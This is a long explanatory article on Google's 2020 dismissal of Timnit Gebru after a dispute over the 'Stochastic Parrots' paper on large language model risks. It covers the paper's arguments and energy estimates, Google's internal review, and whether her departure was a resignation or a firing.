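# Google's ouster of Timnit Gebru over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, 2020–2021

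## The paper, its authors and Google's Ethical AI team

In December 2020, Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text to predict words, which enables them to produce or interpret language. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. By the end of 2021, Google had fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and reorganized the team, and Gebru had founded her own research institute.

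### Gebru, Mitchell and their team

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer and worked at Apple before earning a doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Simonite (2021) follows her career from there to Google in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long article for Wired magazine. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published Gender Shades, a test of services from companies including IBM and Microsoft that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru was working at Microsoft's research lab at the time and had given her bosses little notice that the study covered Microsoft. A product manager questioned her about it, and the lab then promoted a newspaper report of the study on its homepage.

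At Microsoft she also co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets," which proposed that engineers document the data they use to train AI systems, much as makers of electronic components document their parts. In 2016 she counted six other Black people among 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference. She later cofounded Black in AI, which grew out of her email list for Black researchers.

Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016. Her first publication there, on making smile detection work for people of different races and genders, required rounds of meetings with lawyers. In late 2017 she formed the small group that became the Ethical AI team, and she later invited Gebru to co-lead it. Gebru joined in September 2018, although several women who had worked at Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI lab, had warned her that it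 was hostile to women and people of color.

Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher whom they came to regard as an ally. Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, ranked above Bengio, and Jeff Dean, a cofounder of Google Brain and the head of Google's AI research, ranked above Kacholia.

The team had about a dozen members, some of them sociologists and anthropologists. Google had other groups working on the fairness and social effects of AI, which it called responsible AI, but Simonite describes those groups as closer to the company's business priorities. The Ethical AI team mostly did research and influenced products through persuasion. When its members noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, defaulted to "he" if a message mentioned an engineer, one of them spoke quietly to an engineer on the project, and Google eventually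 removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short statements of when an algorithm works well and when it tends to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to restrict its face-recognition service to public figures and to vetted media customers, which cost the company revenue, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

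The team's leaders, Gebru and Mitchell, had poor relations with management. Two months after arriving, Gebru joined a worldwide walkout over Google's treatment of women, and wrote on an internal email list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior posts. Dean and a human resources representative called her in to discuss it. At a later meeting, Mitchell told Dean that performance reviews had unfairly branded her as uncollaborative and held back her pay and promotion, and Gebru said that Google Brain had hired a less experienced man at a more senior level than hers. Gebru then got a promotion and an explanation, which she found dubious, about an incomplete résumé. Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document saying that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags."

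Gebru and another woman warned Dean that a male researcher had faced an earlier accusation of sexual harassment. After he left, his lawyers accused both women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating the man as soon as it received reports. During the Black Lives Matter protests of summer 2020, a colleague posted an enthusiastic note about a new text-generation system on a research mailing list. Gebru replied with a warning that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language. Others continued the thread without mentioning her reply, she called them out for it, and a heated argument about racism and sexism at work followed. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm"; Gebru thought the argument had been productive. Much of this history comes from the two women,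 but nobody involved disputes that the friction began well before the paper.

### How the paper began

Google had a commercial stake in the systems Gebru was warning about. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design behind the language models of the period, in 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. In October 2019 Dean and two search executives told journalists that BERT, one such model, now helped the search engine interpret long queries. A reporter asked whether the advertising team used it too, and one of the executives was sure that it must. In June 2020 OpenAI, a lab in which Microsoft had invested a billion dollars, drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could write fluent sonnets, jokes and computer code. It was trained on almost half a trillion words, compared with 3.3 billion for BERT. That September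 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other responsible AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs.

The paper started on September 8, 2020, when Gebru sent a private message on Twitter to Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, asking whether she knew of any papers on the risks of large language models. According to the timeline in *When the media comes calling* (Bender 2022), a talk to fellow linguists, Bender knew of none and proposed the same day that they write one. Two days later Bender had an outline and a third author, the doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major, and was aiming for the October 7 deadline of FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. On September 15 Gebru brought in four colleagues from her team.

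Google employees' papers had to pass the company's internal publication review before they could be submitted to a journal or conference. Outside experts chosen by the journal or conference then assessed them in peer review. The authors put the paper through Google's system and submitted it on October 7. They also sent it to more than 30 people for comment while it was under peer review at the conference. Google later disputed that they had followed the internal procedure properly.

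### What the paper argues

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ask how big is too big for a language model. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, and 16 gigabytes of training text. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text. The paper surveys earlier work on the downsides of this growth and takes a position on it. It reports no new experiments, as Bender (2022) points out in a talk also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Its argument therefore depends on the studies it cites, and the draft had 128 references.

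The Stochastic Parrots paper took its energy estimates from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing, or computing that deals with human language), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019). These three ran several models for up to a day each, sampled the power that the processors drew, and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had reported. They added 58% for cooling and other overhead, the average for data centers, and converted the total at the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Training BERT once on 64 graphics processors came to 1,507 kilowatt-hours, or 1,438 pounds of CO2. An architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs to find a better one, came to 656,347 kilowatt-hours, or 626,155 pounds. That is 284 tonnes, about what five American cars emit over their lifetimes.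 The published Stochastic Parrots paper gives the 284 tonnes, but for BERT it includes only a comparison of the training energy to that of a trans-American flight, which it puts at about the same.

The larger figure was for a search that Google had run, and it was far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues from Google and Berkeley, including Dean, put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but Google's researchers had used a small stand-in task and run it on efficient chips in an efficient data center. Developers also need to run such a search only once, so its emissions are spread over every model that uses the resulting design.

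It is hard to blame Bender, Gebru and their co-authors for this. The correction appeared in April 2021, a month after their paper, and Patterson and colleagues concede that the stand-in task was easy for outsiders to miss. Strubell and colleagues had given no carbon figures for Google's own chips because there was no public information on their power use. The correction does not remove the worry about emissions, since the same recalculation put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. But it put GShard, a Google model with about 600 billion parameters that uses only a small fraction of them on each word, at 4.3 tonnes. Emissions evidently depend on design and location as well as size, which weakens any argument from parameter counts alone.

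*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also cites an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that an architecture search used about $150,000 of computing to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. Most universities can't afford that. The paper adds that the climate effects of large language models fall on people in the Maldives and flooded parts of Sudan, while nobody builds comparable models for their languages, Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic.

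"Stochastic Parrots" argues that training datasets have become too large to document and that their size doesn't guarantee a variety of viewpoints. The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. The makers of one widely used dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost much of what gay and transgender people write for one another. A model also reflects the language of the time when its developers collected the text, even as movements such as Black Lives Matter change that language.

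"Stochastic Parrots" argues that testing a finished model for bias does not solve the problem. Automatic toxicity detectors rate sentences as more toxic when they merely mention marginalized groups, and a tester has to know beforehand which groups to check. The paper therefore warns of "documentation debt", which arises when datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. This applies the argument of Gebru's Datasheets paper to text.

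**Misdirected research.** About 26% of the papers that "Stochastic Parrots" sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that much of this effort was wasted, because models were beating tests of language understanding without understanding anything. It gave two reasons. Other researchers had removed accidental clues from the test questions and shown that the models had been relying on them. Bender and Alexander Koller had also argued in 2020 that a language pairs form with meaning, so a system trained on form alone has no access to meaning. The test results are evidence about particular models and tests. Bender and Koller's argument is much more contestable, but if it holds, it would apply to any system trained purely on text, however large.

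The title comes from the paper's argument that people mistake fluent text for meaningful text. Readers automatically imagine someone who meant something by what they read, but a language model, the authors write, strings together linguistic forms according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), so the coherence comes from the reader. Extremists could therefore use GPT-3 to fill a message board with posts that seem to come from sympathizers, and a fluent mistranslation can pass for what a person said. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Separately, the authors warn that users can extract personal details from the training data, and more of them from larger models.

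The paper describes the models of 2020. Later models are far more capable, and by 2023 some scored well on many tests of language understanding, although critics say a model can do this by exploiting accidental patterns in the test text.

The paper's recommendations are milder than its title. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs beforehand, report the energy they use, and collect only as much data as they can afford to document. They suggest consulting early with people a system might affect and holding "pre-mortems," in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They do not call for a halt. They acknowledge that larger models had improved speech recognition, and therefore captions for deaf people, and wonder whether watermarks in machine-written text might allow such uses while limiting the harm. Bender told her university's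 news service, UW News, that this was the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. An academic who read the submitted version found it "middle of the road," Simonite reports, and Mitchell had expected people to find it boring.

### Who wrote it

The paper had seven authors, five of them at Google when they wrote it. Bender lists them as herself and McMillan-Major at the University of Washington, and Gebru, Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Mark Díaz at Google. Two days after Gebru's exit, MIT Technology Review counted six coauthors, four of them at Google, which matches Bender's list if Gebru is left out.

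The published version lists only four authors: Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell," whose affiliation is "The Aether." The acknowledgments state that the paper is the work of seven people, but that "some were required by their employer to remove their names." Gebru had left Google by then and signed as a member of Black in AI. Mitchell was still a Google employee when the final text was submitted on January 24, 2021, and her pseudonym adds "Sh" to her first and last names. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and Díaz are not listed as authors, but the acknowledgments thank them for their comments, in a long list that also includes Samy Bengio.

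## The dispute over Google's internal review of the paper

Google ordered the authors to withdraw the paper about six weeks after approving it. Gebru called the order censorship. Dean said the review that led to the order was part of the company's regular process.

### From the first notice to the six-page reply

Gebru told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before the authors began writing it, according to her email, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that over the next two months they asked her for updates but gave her no feedback. In October Dean wrote her a glowing annual review and suggested that she work with other teams on making language software consistent with Google's AI principles. She replied by telling him about the paper. He answered that it was "definitely not my area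 of expertise" but that he would learn from reading it. Simonite reports that Gebru also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal panel that reviewed new technology. Croak thought it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but Gebru never got the chance to send one.

Accounts differ slightly on when the paper was approved. According to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, Gebru submitted it for internal review on October 7 and Google approved it a day later. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), summarizing a letter by Google employees, reports that Bengio and a subject expert approved it in September. Dean accepts that the paper was approved.

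On Thursday, November 19, a meeting appeared on Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it began, and nobody would tell her what it was for. There, Kacholia told her that "it has been decided" that she must withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. The deadline was November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, a date unrelated to the conference's schedule. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but being vague about the reasons.

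Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day, November 26. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes, the document proposed no specific edits. It included complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of large language models to avoid the problems described.

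Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply. She still didn't know whose feedback it was, so she titled the reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google." She sent it to Kacholia on November 27 and wrote that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders." She told MIT Technology Review that December that she had wanted to know whether Google was asking her to add a section or remove one. Kacholia answered the following Monday by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names from it.

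Google later explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. In a comment on *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader who disclaimed inside knowledge defended that kind of fear. The reader argued that an engineer whose technical criticism became known risked being accused of racism, attacked by an online mob or drawn into a lawsuit. That might justify withholding the critics' names, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the criticism, which Kacholia could have sent without them.

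### Dean's case against the paper

Dean gave the company's reasons in an email to staff on December 3, the day after Gebru's exit. His argument comes down to three stated premises and one that he leaves unstated:

1. Google requires two weeks for internal publication review, and the authors gave one day.
2. They submitted the paper to the conference without waiting for reviewers' feedback.
3. The paper ignored relevant research, both on the energy efficiency of large models and on ways of reducing their bias.
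4. (Unstated) The right remedy for these faults was to withdraw the paper or remove the Google names, and not to revise it.

Nobody seems to deny that the paper was submitted for review with less than the required two weeks' notice. But on December 7, Gebru's colleagues published a letter through Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 walkout, saying that Google had approved many papers that missed the requirement and applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily." They cited figures from Google's own records, in which most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. The Verge (2020) reviewed the internal analysis behind the figures.

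The figures support the first half of that charge better than the second. If Google routinely waived the rule, breaking it can't explain why this paper got such unusual treatment. Showing discrimination would require a comparison between authors, and 41% is an overall rate. The figures also measure when papers were approved, while the rule concerns when they were submitted, and a paper submitted two weeks ahead could still be approved at the last minute. Google's complaint about short notice is also fair. Gebru had told several people that the paper was coming, but reviewers needed a draft, and nobody can check a long literature survey properly in a day.

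The 41% figure bears more directly on the complaint that the paper was submitted without feedback, because when approval came after the deadline, the authors had presumably submitted their work without it. Gebru and her co-authors did have approval, as Dean acknowledges: "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback, it was approved for submission and submitted." If somebody approved the paper too soon, the approver was at least partly at fault. Dean adds that a "cross functional team" from different parts of the company reviewed the paper afterwards and that the authors received feedback. The colleagues replied that the authors got nothing in writing and had no chance to discuss the objections with anyone involved.

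Dean said the paper missed relevant research, and he wrote that Google aimed to make its internal review as rigorous as that of peer-reviewed journals. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, found this surprising. He wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review." Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin of Reuters that the standard review looked for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Papers on ethics had sometimes received closer scrutiny. Gebru said that public relations and policy staff had objected to wording in her team's earlier work and watered down its results, and she had expected the same again.

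The draft's 128 references show diligence, but a long list can still omit work that contradicts the argument. The authors' efforts to find criticism are better evidence of completeness. Gebru says they sought comments from four groups: developers of large language models, researchers working on bias in them, people who used them, and people likely to disagree with the paper. MIT Technology Review found that the draft also mentioned several efforts to reduce the models' size and cost and to measure their bias, and that it argued these had not been enough. So Dean's charge has to be that the authors missed or misjudged particular studies, but he named none on either subject in his email. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references.

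The weakest part of Google's case is its unstated premise that the paper's flaws called for withdrawal rather than revision. Dean himself wrote that papers "often require changes" during internal review. A missing citation takes an afternoon to add. When Google demanded withdrawal, the deadline for the final text was more than a month away, according to the colleagues' letter. Other Google researchers told Simonite that papers on AI quite often worried the company before publication, but that authors could usually work through their managers' objections.

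FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper. Because they had no stake in Google's products, their decision is evidence against the claim that it fell below a reasonable standard for publication, though it doesn't show that every criticism was wrong. The published version still contains the mistaken emissions estimate for an architecture search, which someone at Google was better placed to catch than any outside reviewer.

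### The energy objection

Dean complained about the paper's treatment of energy use so often that some colleagues joked about carving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone. The complaint concerned one of the paper's eight sections. Outsiders can check this objection more closely than the others because Dean later co-wrote a paper that corrected the energy estimate.

Patterson and colleagues found that the architecture-search estimate was 88 times too high. Mistaking the small stand-in task for full-size training inflated it by a factor of 18.7, and correcting that alone would lower the estimate from 284 tonnes to about 15. Google's efficient equipment accounts for the remaining factor of almost five, so most of the error would have arisen whichever organization had run the search.

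Anyone who cites such a search as an example of waste should also count the emissions it later saved. This one produced the Evolved Transformer, a design that matched the standard design's accuracy on a translation task with 25% less energy. Google then used it to train Meena, a chatbot, which by the corrected accounting saved about 48 tonnes of emissions, some 15 times what the search had produced.

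The correction vindicates Dean's general point that the 2019 figures gave a poor picture of what efficient training could achieve, but not his charge against Gebru and her co-authors. It came five months after the order to withdraw, so the draft could not have cited it. However, researchers had been publishing methods for compressing models since at least 2015, and Google's own GShard dates from 2020, so Dean could reasonably have asked for more discussion of such work on efficiency.

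Google had the facts needed to correct the estimate. If the reviewers knew in November 2020 that the figure was wrong, they could have told their five colleagues, who would have had good reason to fix it. If they didn't know, the error can't have been their reason for rejecting the paper. Dean's email does not mention the error.

Patterson and colleagues blamed the mistake on how rarely developers report energy use. They agreed that efficiency should count when conferences judge papers, and asked researchers to publish their measurements. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors would have welcomed this conclusion.

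### Was the paper one-sided?

There is a more serious case for calling the paper too bleak than the one the confidential document seems to have made. "Stochastic Parrots" collects the risks of large language models and discusses their benefits only briefly, so a reader cannot learn from it whether a given model is worth building.

Bender answered this in an interview with Tech Brew (2021). She said the paper was meant to collect the risks of large language models in one place, not to compare them with the benefits, because developers were rushing to build ever larger models with little thought for the risks. She added that a large language model is not itself an application, so whether its benefits outweigh its risks depends on what people use it for and how.

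This is a good defense of the paper's scope, since a survey of drawbacks is useful even if it leaves the solutions to others. It fits the title less well, because asking whether language models can be *too* big means asking whether the drawbacks of greater size outweigh the benefits, which requires estimating both. But if Bender is right that the balance depends on the use, Google's claim that it had engineered its own uses to avoid the problems was the kind of claim the debate needed. Google could have given the authors its evidence and asked them to discuss it.

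### Quality control, business interests and censorship

"Censorship" usually refers to something governments do. Gebru's supporters use the word for a company that stops its researchers from publishing a well-supported finding, or makes them weaken it, because the finding is unwelcome. Quality control checks whether the claims are true and well supported, and authors can pass it by fixing the problems it finds. A company may also hold back sound work to protect its business, for instance if a paper would reveal a trade secret, and researchers who take a corporate job generally accept that.

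Every company has a business interest in protecting its reputation. If that interest is a good enough reason to alter a paper, then nothing a company does to its researchers' work could count as censorship. It seems better to judge a change by its effect on readers. If a company cuts the details of an unreleased chip, readers learn less but what they learn is still accurate, whereas softening a finding that the evidence supports misleads them about what the researchers found.

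Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review, an extra round of checks that asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects. These included China, Israel, religion, the oil industry, face analysis, possible bias in Google's own services, and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020, before anyone had thought of the Stochastic Parrots paper. According to an internal page, even projects that seemed inoffensive could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

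Consultation of this kind is not censorship by itself, and a lawyer may well spot a real problem. But according to Reuters, Google asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively. Such a request concerns a paper's conclusions, and it is censorship if the evidence supported the negative view.

The best-known of Reuters' examples is less clear. In the summer of 2020, a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks videos on services like YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone." The manager added that they need not "hide from the real challenges" the technology posed. Together, the remarks could be ordinary editorial advice. However, the draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization, and the published version replaced them with other material. Advice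 about tone is harmless if it leaves the substance intact, but some of the substance was apparently lost here. Google declined to comment on the story.

Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained of a more direct intervention. In a long internal email, he objected to changes that company lawyers had made to a different paper on large language models, which came out after Gebru's exit. He said the lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology, and he compared this to "Big Brother stepping in." Removing Google's name could be defended as protecting the business, but it also keeps readers from learning whose systems have the problem. Carlini's email is the only public evidence of the edits, but if he described them accurately, playing down the results was censorship by the definition above.

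Google did at least let that paper appear with changes, whereas it offered Gebru no changes that would have saved hers. Kacholia also gave the authors the option of publishing Gebru's paper without Google employees' names, though any serious errors would have misled readers just as much without those names. Both facts make quality control a poor description of the November order. The option to remove the names suggests that the company cared mainly about its association with the paper. It also weakens the strongest version of the censorship charge, since Bender and McMillan-Major could have published the same text. But Google's researchers would have lost the credit for their work, and readers would not have known that people inside the company shared these worries.

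### Who decided, and why

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision, but it is unclear who first objected to the paper. The product leaders Kacholia mentioned remain unnamed, as do the people who wrote the document Bengio read out. Gebru suspected particular vice presidents and could not imagine that Dean had started it. Simonite, writing six months later, could not establish exactly who had wanted the paper stopped or why.

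The most popular explanation is a commercial motive. In *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, Kahn (2020) points out that BERT ran best on specialized chips that Google rented out through its cloud business, so the company gained whenever others adopted the model. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Meredith Whittaker, the faculty director of the AI Now Institute and a former Google employee who had clashed with its management, told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used censorship to retaliate against Gebru. She cited the company's interest in the technology but no evidence about the decision itself.

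The paper posed little threat to Google, which weakens this explanation. Many of its criticisms were already in print. OpenAI had included a substantial section on bias and environmental impact in its own paper on GPT-3, then its only commercial product, and that paper won an award at the field's leading conference. The Language Log blogger read the published Stochastic Parrots paper and thought it too bland to cause Google any real problem. Google's managers may have misjudged the threat, and they had apparently called the paper too bleak. But the weaker the threat, the more plausible other explanations become. Some people at Google suspected a turf war, in which the other responsible AI groups resented Gebru's team for moving into their area. Gebru doubted that the paper alone explained her ouster. On December 1 she offered to take her name off it if Google would tell her who had reviewed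 it and how.

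## Whether Gebru resigned or was fired, and the protests that followed

Google ended Gebru's employment the day after she made that offer, saying she had promised to leave if it refused her conditions. The two sides largely agree on what she wrote and mostly dispute whether it counted as a resignation.

### November 30 to December 2

Gebru had set off on a cross-country road trip that Saturday and had reached New Mexico by Monday, November 30, when Kacholia's request for confirmation arrived. Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style legal protection for ethical AI researchers, given the "censorship & intimidation" that some groups faced.

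On Tuesday she sent two emails, which people often confuse. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper and asked for an account of the review and a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, Simonite reports, she would leave once she had time to make sure her team would not be too destabilized. According to The Next Web (2020), she acknowledged writing that she would "work on a last date." Dean similarly said that she would leave and "work on an end date," and added that she had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. Platformer published her other email in full but not this one, so outsiders have had to rely on descriptions of it.

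The second email, which did not discuss her leaving Google, went to an internal mailing list called Google Brain Women and Allies. Two colleagues were writing a document about how few women the organization had hired. By Gebru's figures, women made up about 14% of that year's hires. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents, because no leader would be held accountable for the result. Bengio had hired 39% women, she wrote, and had "zero incentive" to do so. She added that diversity targets, mentoring and endless discussions didn't matter either. She then described the order to withdraw the paper, and asked whether confidential feedback through human resources was normal or happened only to people "like me who are constantly dehumanized." She recommended holding leaders accountable and finding ways to press the company from outside, such as through the Congressional Black Caucus, which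 she believed had first forced technology companies to report their diversity figures.

On Wednesday evening, in Austin, Gebru got a message from one of the people she managed: "You resigned??" She then found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. Gebru posted the reply on Twitter, and Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduces it. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to conditions "#1 and #2," respected Gebru's "decision to leave Google as a result" and was accepting her resignation. But Kacholia said the job should end that day, "faster than your email reflects," because parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager." Google had also cut off Gebru's work account.

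Gebru tweeted that Dean had fired her for the email to the list. She also tweeted "No one told me that I was fired," and explained that she had asked for conditions and said she would respond after her vacation. Vice reported that her manager, Bengio, had not known of any resignation. Alex Hanna, a researcher on Gebru's team, found it "incredibly wild" to hear from a vice president that Gebru, her boss, had resigned when she hadn't, according to Data Center Dynamics. Gebru told NPR (2020) that people had coined the word "resignated" for what Google had done to her.

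### Resignation or dismissal

Whether a departure is a resignation or a dismissal depends on whether the worker or the employer ends the job. In a conditional resignation, the worker promises to leave if something happens, such as the employer refusing a request. Constructive dismissal is harder to spot because the worker formally quits, but only after the employer has made the job intolerable. Gebru told MIT Technology Review she had thought Google might "make me miserable enough to leave," which could have been constructive dismissal. But she doesn't allege that, because she denies quitting.

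Google argues that Gebru gave it an ultimatum, and that once it refused her conditions, she had resigned by her own terms, with only the date left open. By this account, Google set an early date because of her email to the list, in which Gebru, a manager, had, in Dean's words, told hundreds of people to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Gebru told Bloomberg, in an interview that NDTV republished, that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper. Google had no duty to bargain with her, and anyone who threatens to leave unless their employer gives way has to expect that the employer may let them go.

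Gebru responds that she named no date and proposed to work one out, and that Google then picked the day itself and gave her conduct as the reason. The last point weakens Google's account the most, because an employer doesn't need a complaint about a worker's behavior to accept a resignation. If Kacholia had only refused the conditions and asked when Gebru would like to leave, it would be much harder to call this a firing.

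Dean's description of the second email was also too broad. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents and suggested other ways of pursuing the same goal. But she was so dismissive of targets and mentoring that a reader could easily think she was calling the company's diversity programs a waste of time, and Google had some reason to be annoyed that a manager wrote this to staff. The email might have been grounds for discipline, or even dismissal, but it isn't evidence that she resigned.

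California's Employment Development Department (EDD) routinely has to decide whether someone quit or was fired, because people who quit without good cause cannot claim unemployment benefits. Its guidance covers only those benefits and would not decide a lawsuit, but it is a careful official attempt to define who ended a job. *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* uses the term "moving party" for the person who set in motion the events that ended the employment. If neither side wanted to continue, the moving party is whoever first severed the relationship by words or actions, and it matters little who started the conversation.

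California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* covers employers who end a job before the date the worker proposed. In one case, a worker gave notice on October 24 that she would quit on November 15, but her employer let her work only until October 31. The state's appeals board held that the employer had discharged her, because she lost wages. Another worker gave notice that she would quit at the end of December. Her employer had her stop work on December 26 but paid her through the end of the month, so the board held that she had quit.

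Everyone agrees that Gebru meant to work past December 2, and Kacholia conceded this with the phrase "faster than your email reflects." Kacholia promised a final paycheck but did not mention pay for any later period. Under the rule, Gebru was likely dismissed if Google paid her nothing beyond that day, though Google's case would be better if it paid her for a reasonable transition.

Vice argued that California law treats a worker as fired if she gives a leaving date and the employer then terminates her immediately, "as Gebru was." But Gebru had given no date, so the rule does not fit her case exactly. Without a date, it is harder to say how much pay she lost, or that she had resigned at all, because the board allows employers to take a resignation at face value only if it is "clear and unequivocal."

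The precedent in the guidance that best supports Google involves a woman who resigned, effective when her employer found a replacement. After she missed three days, the employer told her not to come back because it would handle her work itself. The board held that she had quit, so a resignation can depend on something the employer controls. However, that woman had already decided to leave and only the date was open, whereas Gebru had made leaving itself conditional. Even if Google's refusal turned Gebru's email into a resignation, Google did not let her work the transition period that came with it.

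The guidance has two other categories that might seem to help Google:

- **Mutual misunderstanding.** A company president told a worker that they "should part company," and the worker then announced that he was leaving. Each thought the other had ended the job, and the board treated it as neither a quit nor a discharge. Kacholia may have honestly read Gebru's email as a resignation, but she evidently knew that Gebru expected to stay longer.
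- **Constructive quit.** A worker counts as having quit if he knowingly does something that leaves the employer no reasonable alternative to firing him. The board applied this to a truck driver who lost his license for drunk driving. Google had reasonable alternatives, the simplest of which was to ask Gebru for a date.

In another case, a man gave notice to take a new job, which then fell through. The board wrote that the most pertinent question was whether he could have kept working on the day he left. He could have, so he had quit. Gebru could not have kept working after December 2, even if she had wanted to. "Fired" therefore seems more accurate, although she had just offered to leave on certain conditions.

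### Retaliation and discrimination

In an open letter published on December 3, Gebru's colleagues called the firing retaliatory, meaning that Google had punished her for complaining about discrimination and working conditions. This was a more serious charge than saying she had been fired, since a firing is not necessarily unlawful or discriminatory.

The best evidence of retaliation is Kacholia's email, in which she gave "certain aspects" of Gebru's message to the list as the reason for ending her job that day. Kacholia didn't specify which aspects. Much of the message was a complaint about how Google treated women and Black employees, and if Kacholia meant that complaint, she came close to admitting retaliation. If she meant Gebru's advice to stop writing documents, Google has a defense, but an awkward one, because Gebru's reason for the advice was that the company ignored such complaints.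 The order to withdraw the paper came 12 days before Gebru's message, so if the order was retaliation, it was for her earlier complaints.

Showing discrimination would require some reason to think that Google would have treated another person in Gebru's position differently. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Google employee and a friend of Gebru's, told NPR that the company would not have let a white man go for similar behavior. Leslie Miley, another former employee, thought the same (Allyn, 2020). Both knew the company, but they offered opinions and did not identify a comparable case.

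Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) includes a comparison by Guardian reporter Julia Carrie Wong. Google had given Andy Rubin, an executive who faced allegations of sexual misconduct, $90 million and a hero's farewell. The contrast is embarrassing for Google, but we can learn little from it about how the company would have treated a white research manager who had sent the same two emails.

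Gebru's account of becoming a manager is closer to what is needed because it compares her with her peers, though it rests on her word and concerns an earlier decision. She told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of others, whether she knew that managers could get fired for things. She said she asked colleagues at her level who had become managers, and none of them had faced such a discussion. She had already told Bloomberg in August 2020, months before the dispute, that managers held her outspokenness on diversity against her. The numbers are too small for a statistical comparison, since Gebru says she was Google's first Black woman research scientist and that only two more followed, among hundreds of researchers.

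Gebru's conduct may also offer a non-discriminatory explanation for her ouster. Besides the colleague who called her behavior "very far outside the norm," Simonite found others who thought she had behaved in ways unbecoming of a corporate researcher, though even they saw Google's response as ham-handed. Unusual conduct would help Google against the charge of discrimination, because a white man who behaved the same way might also have lost his job. It helps less against the charge of retaliation, since much of what bothered people was her complaints about racism and sexism.

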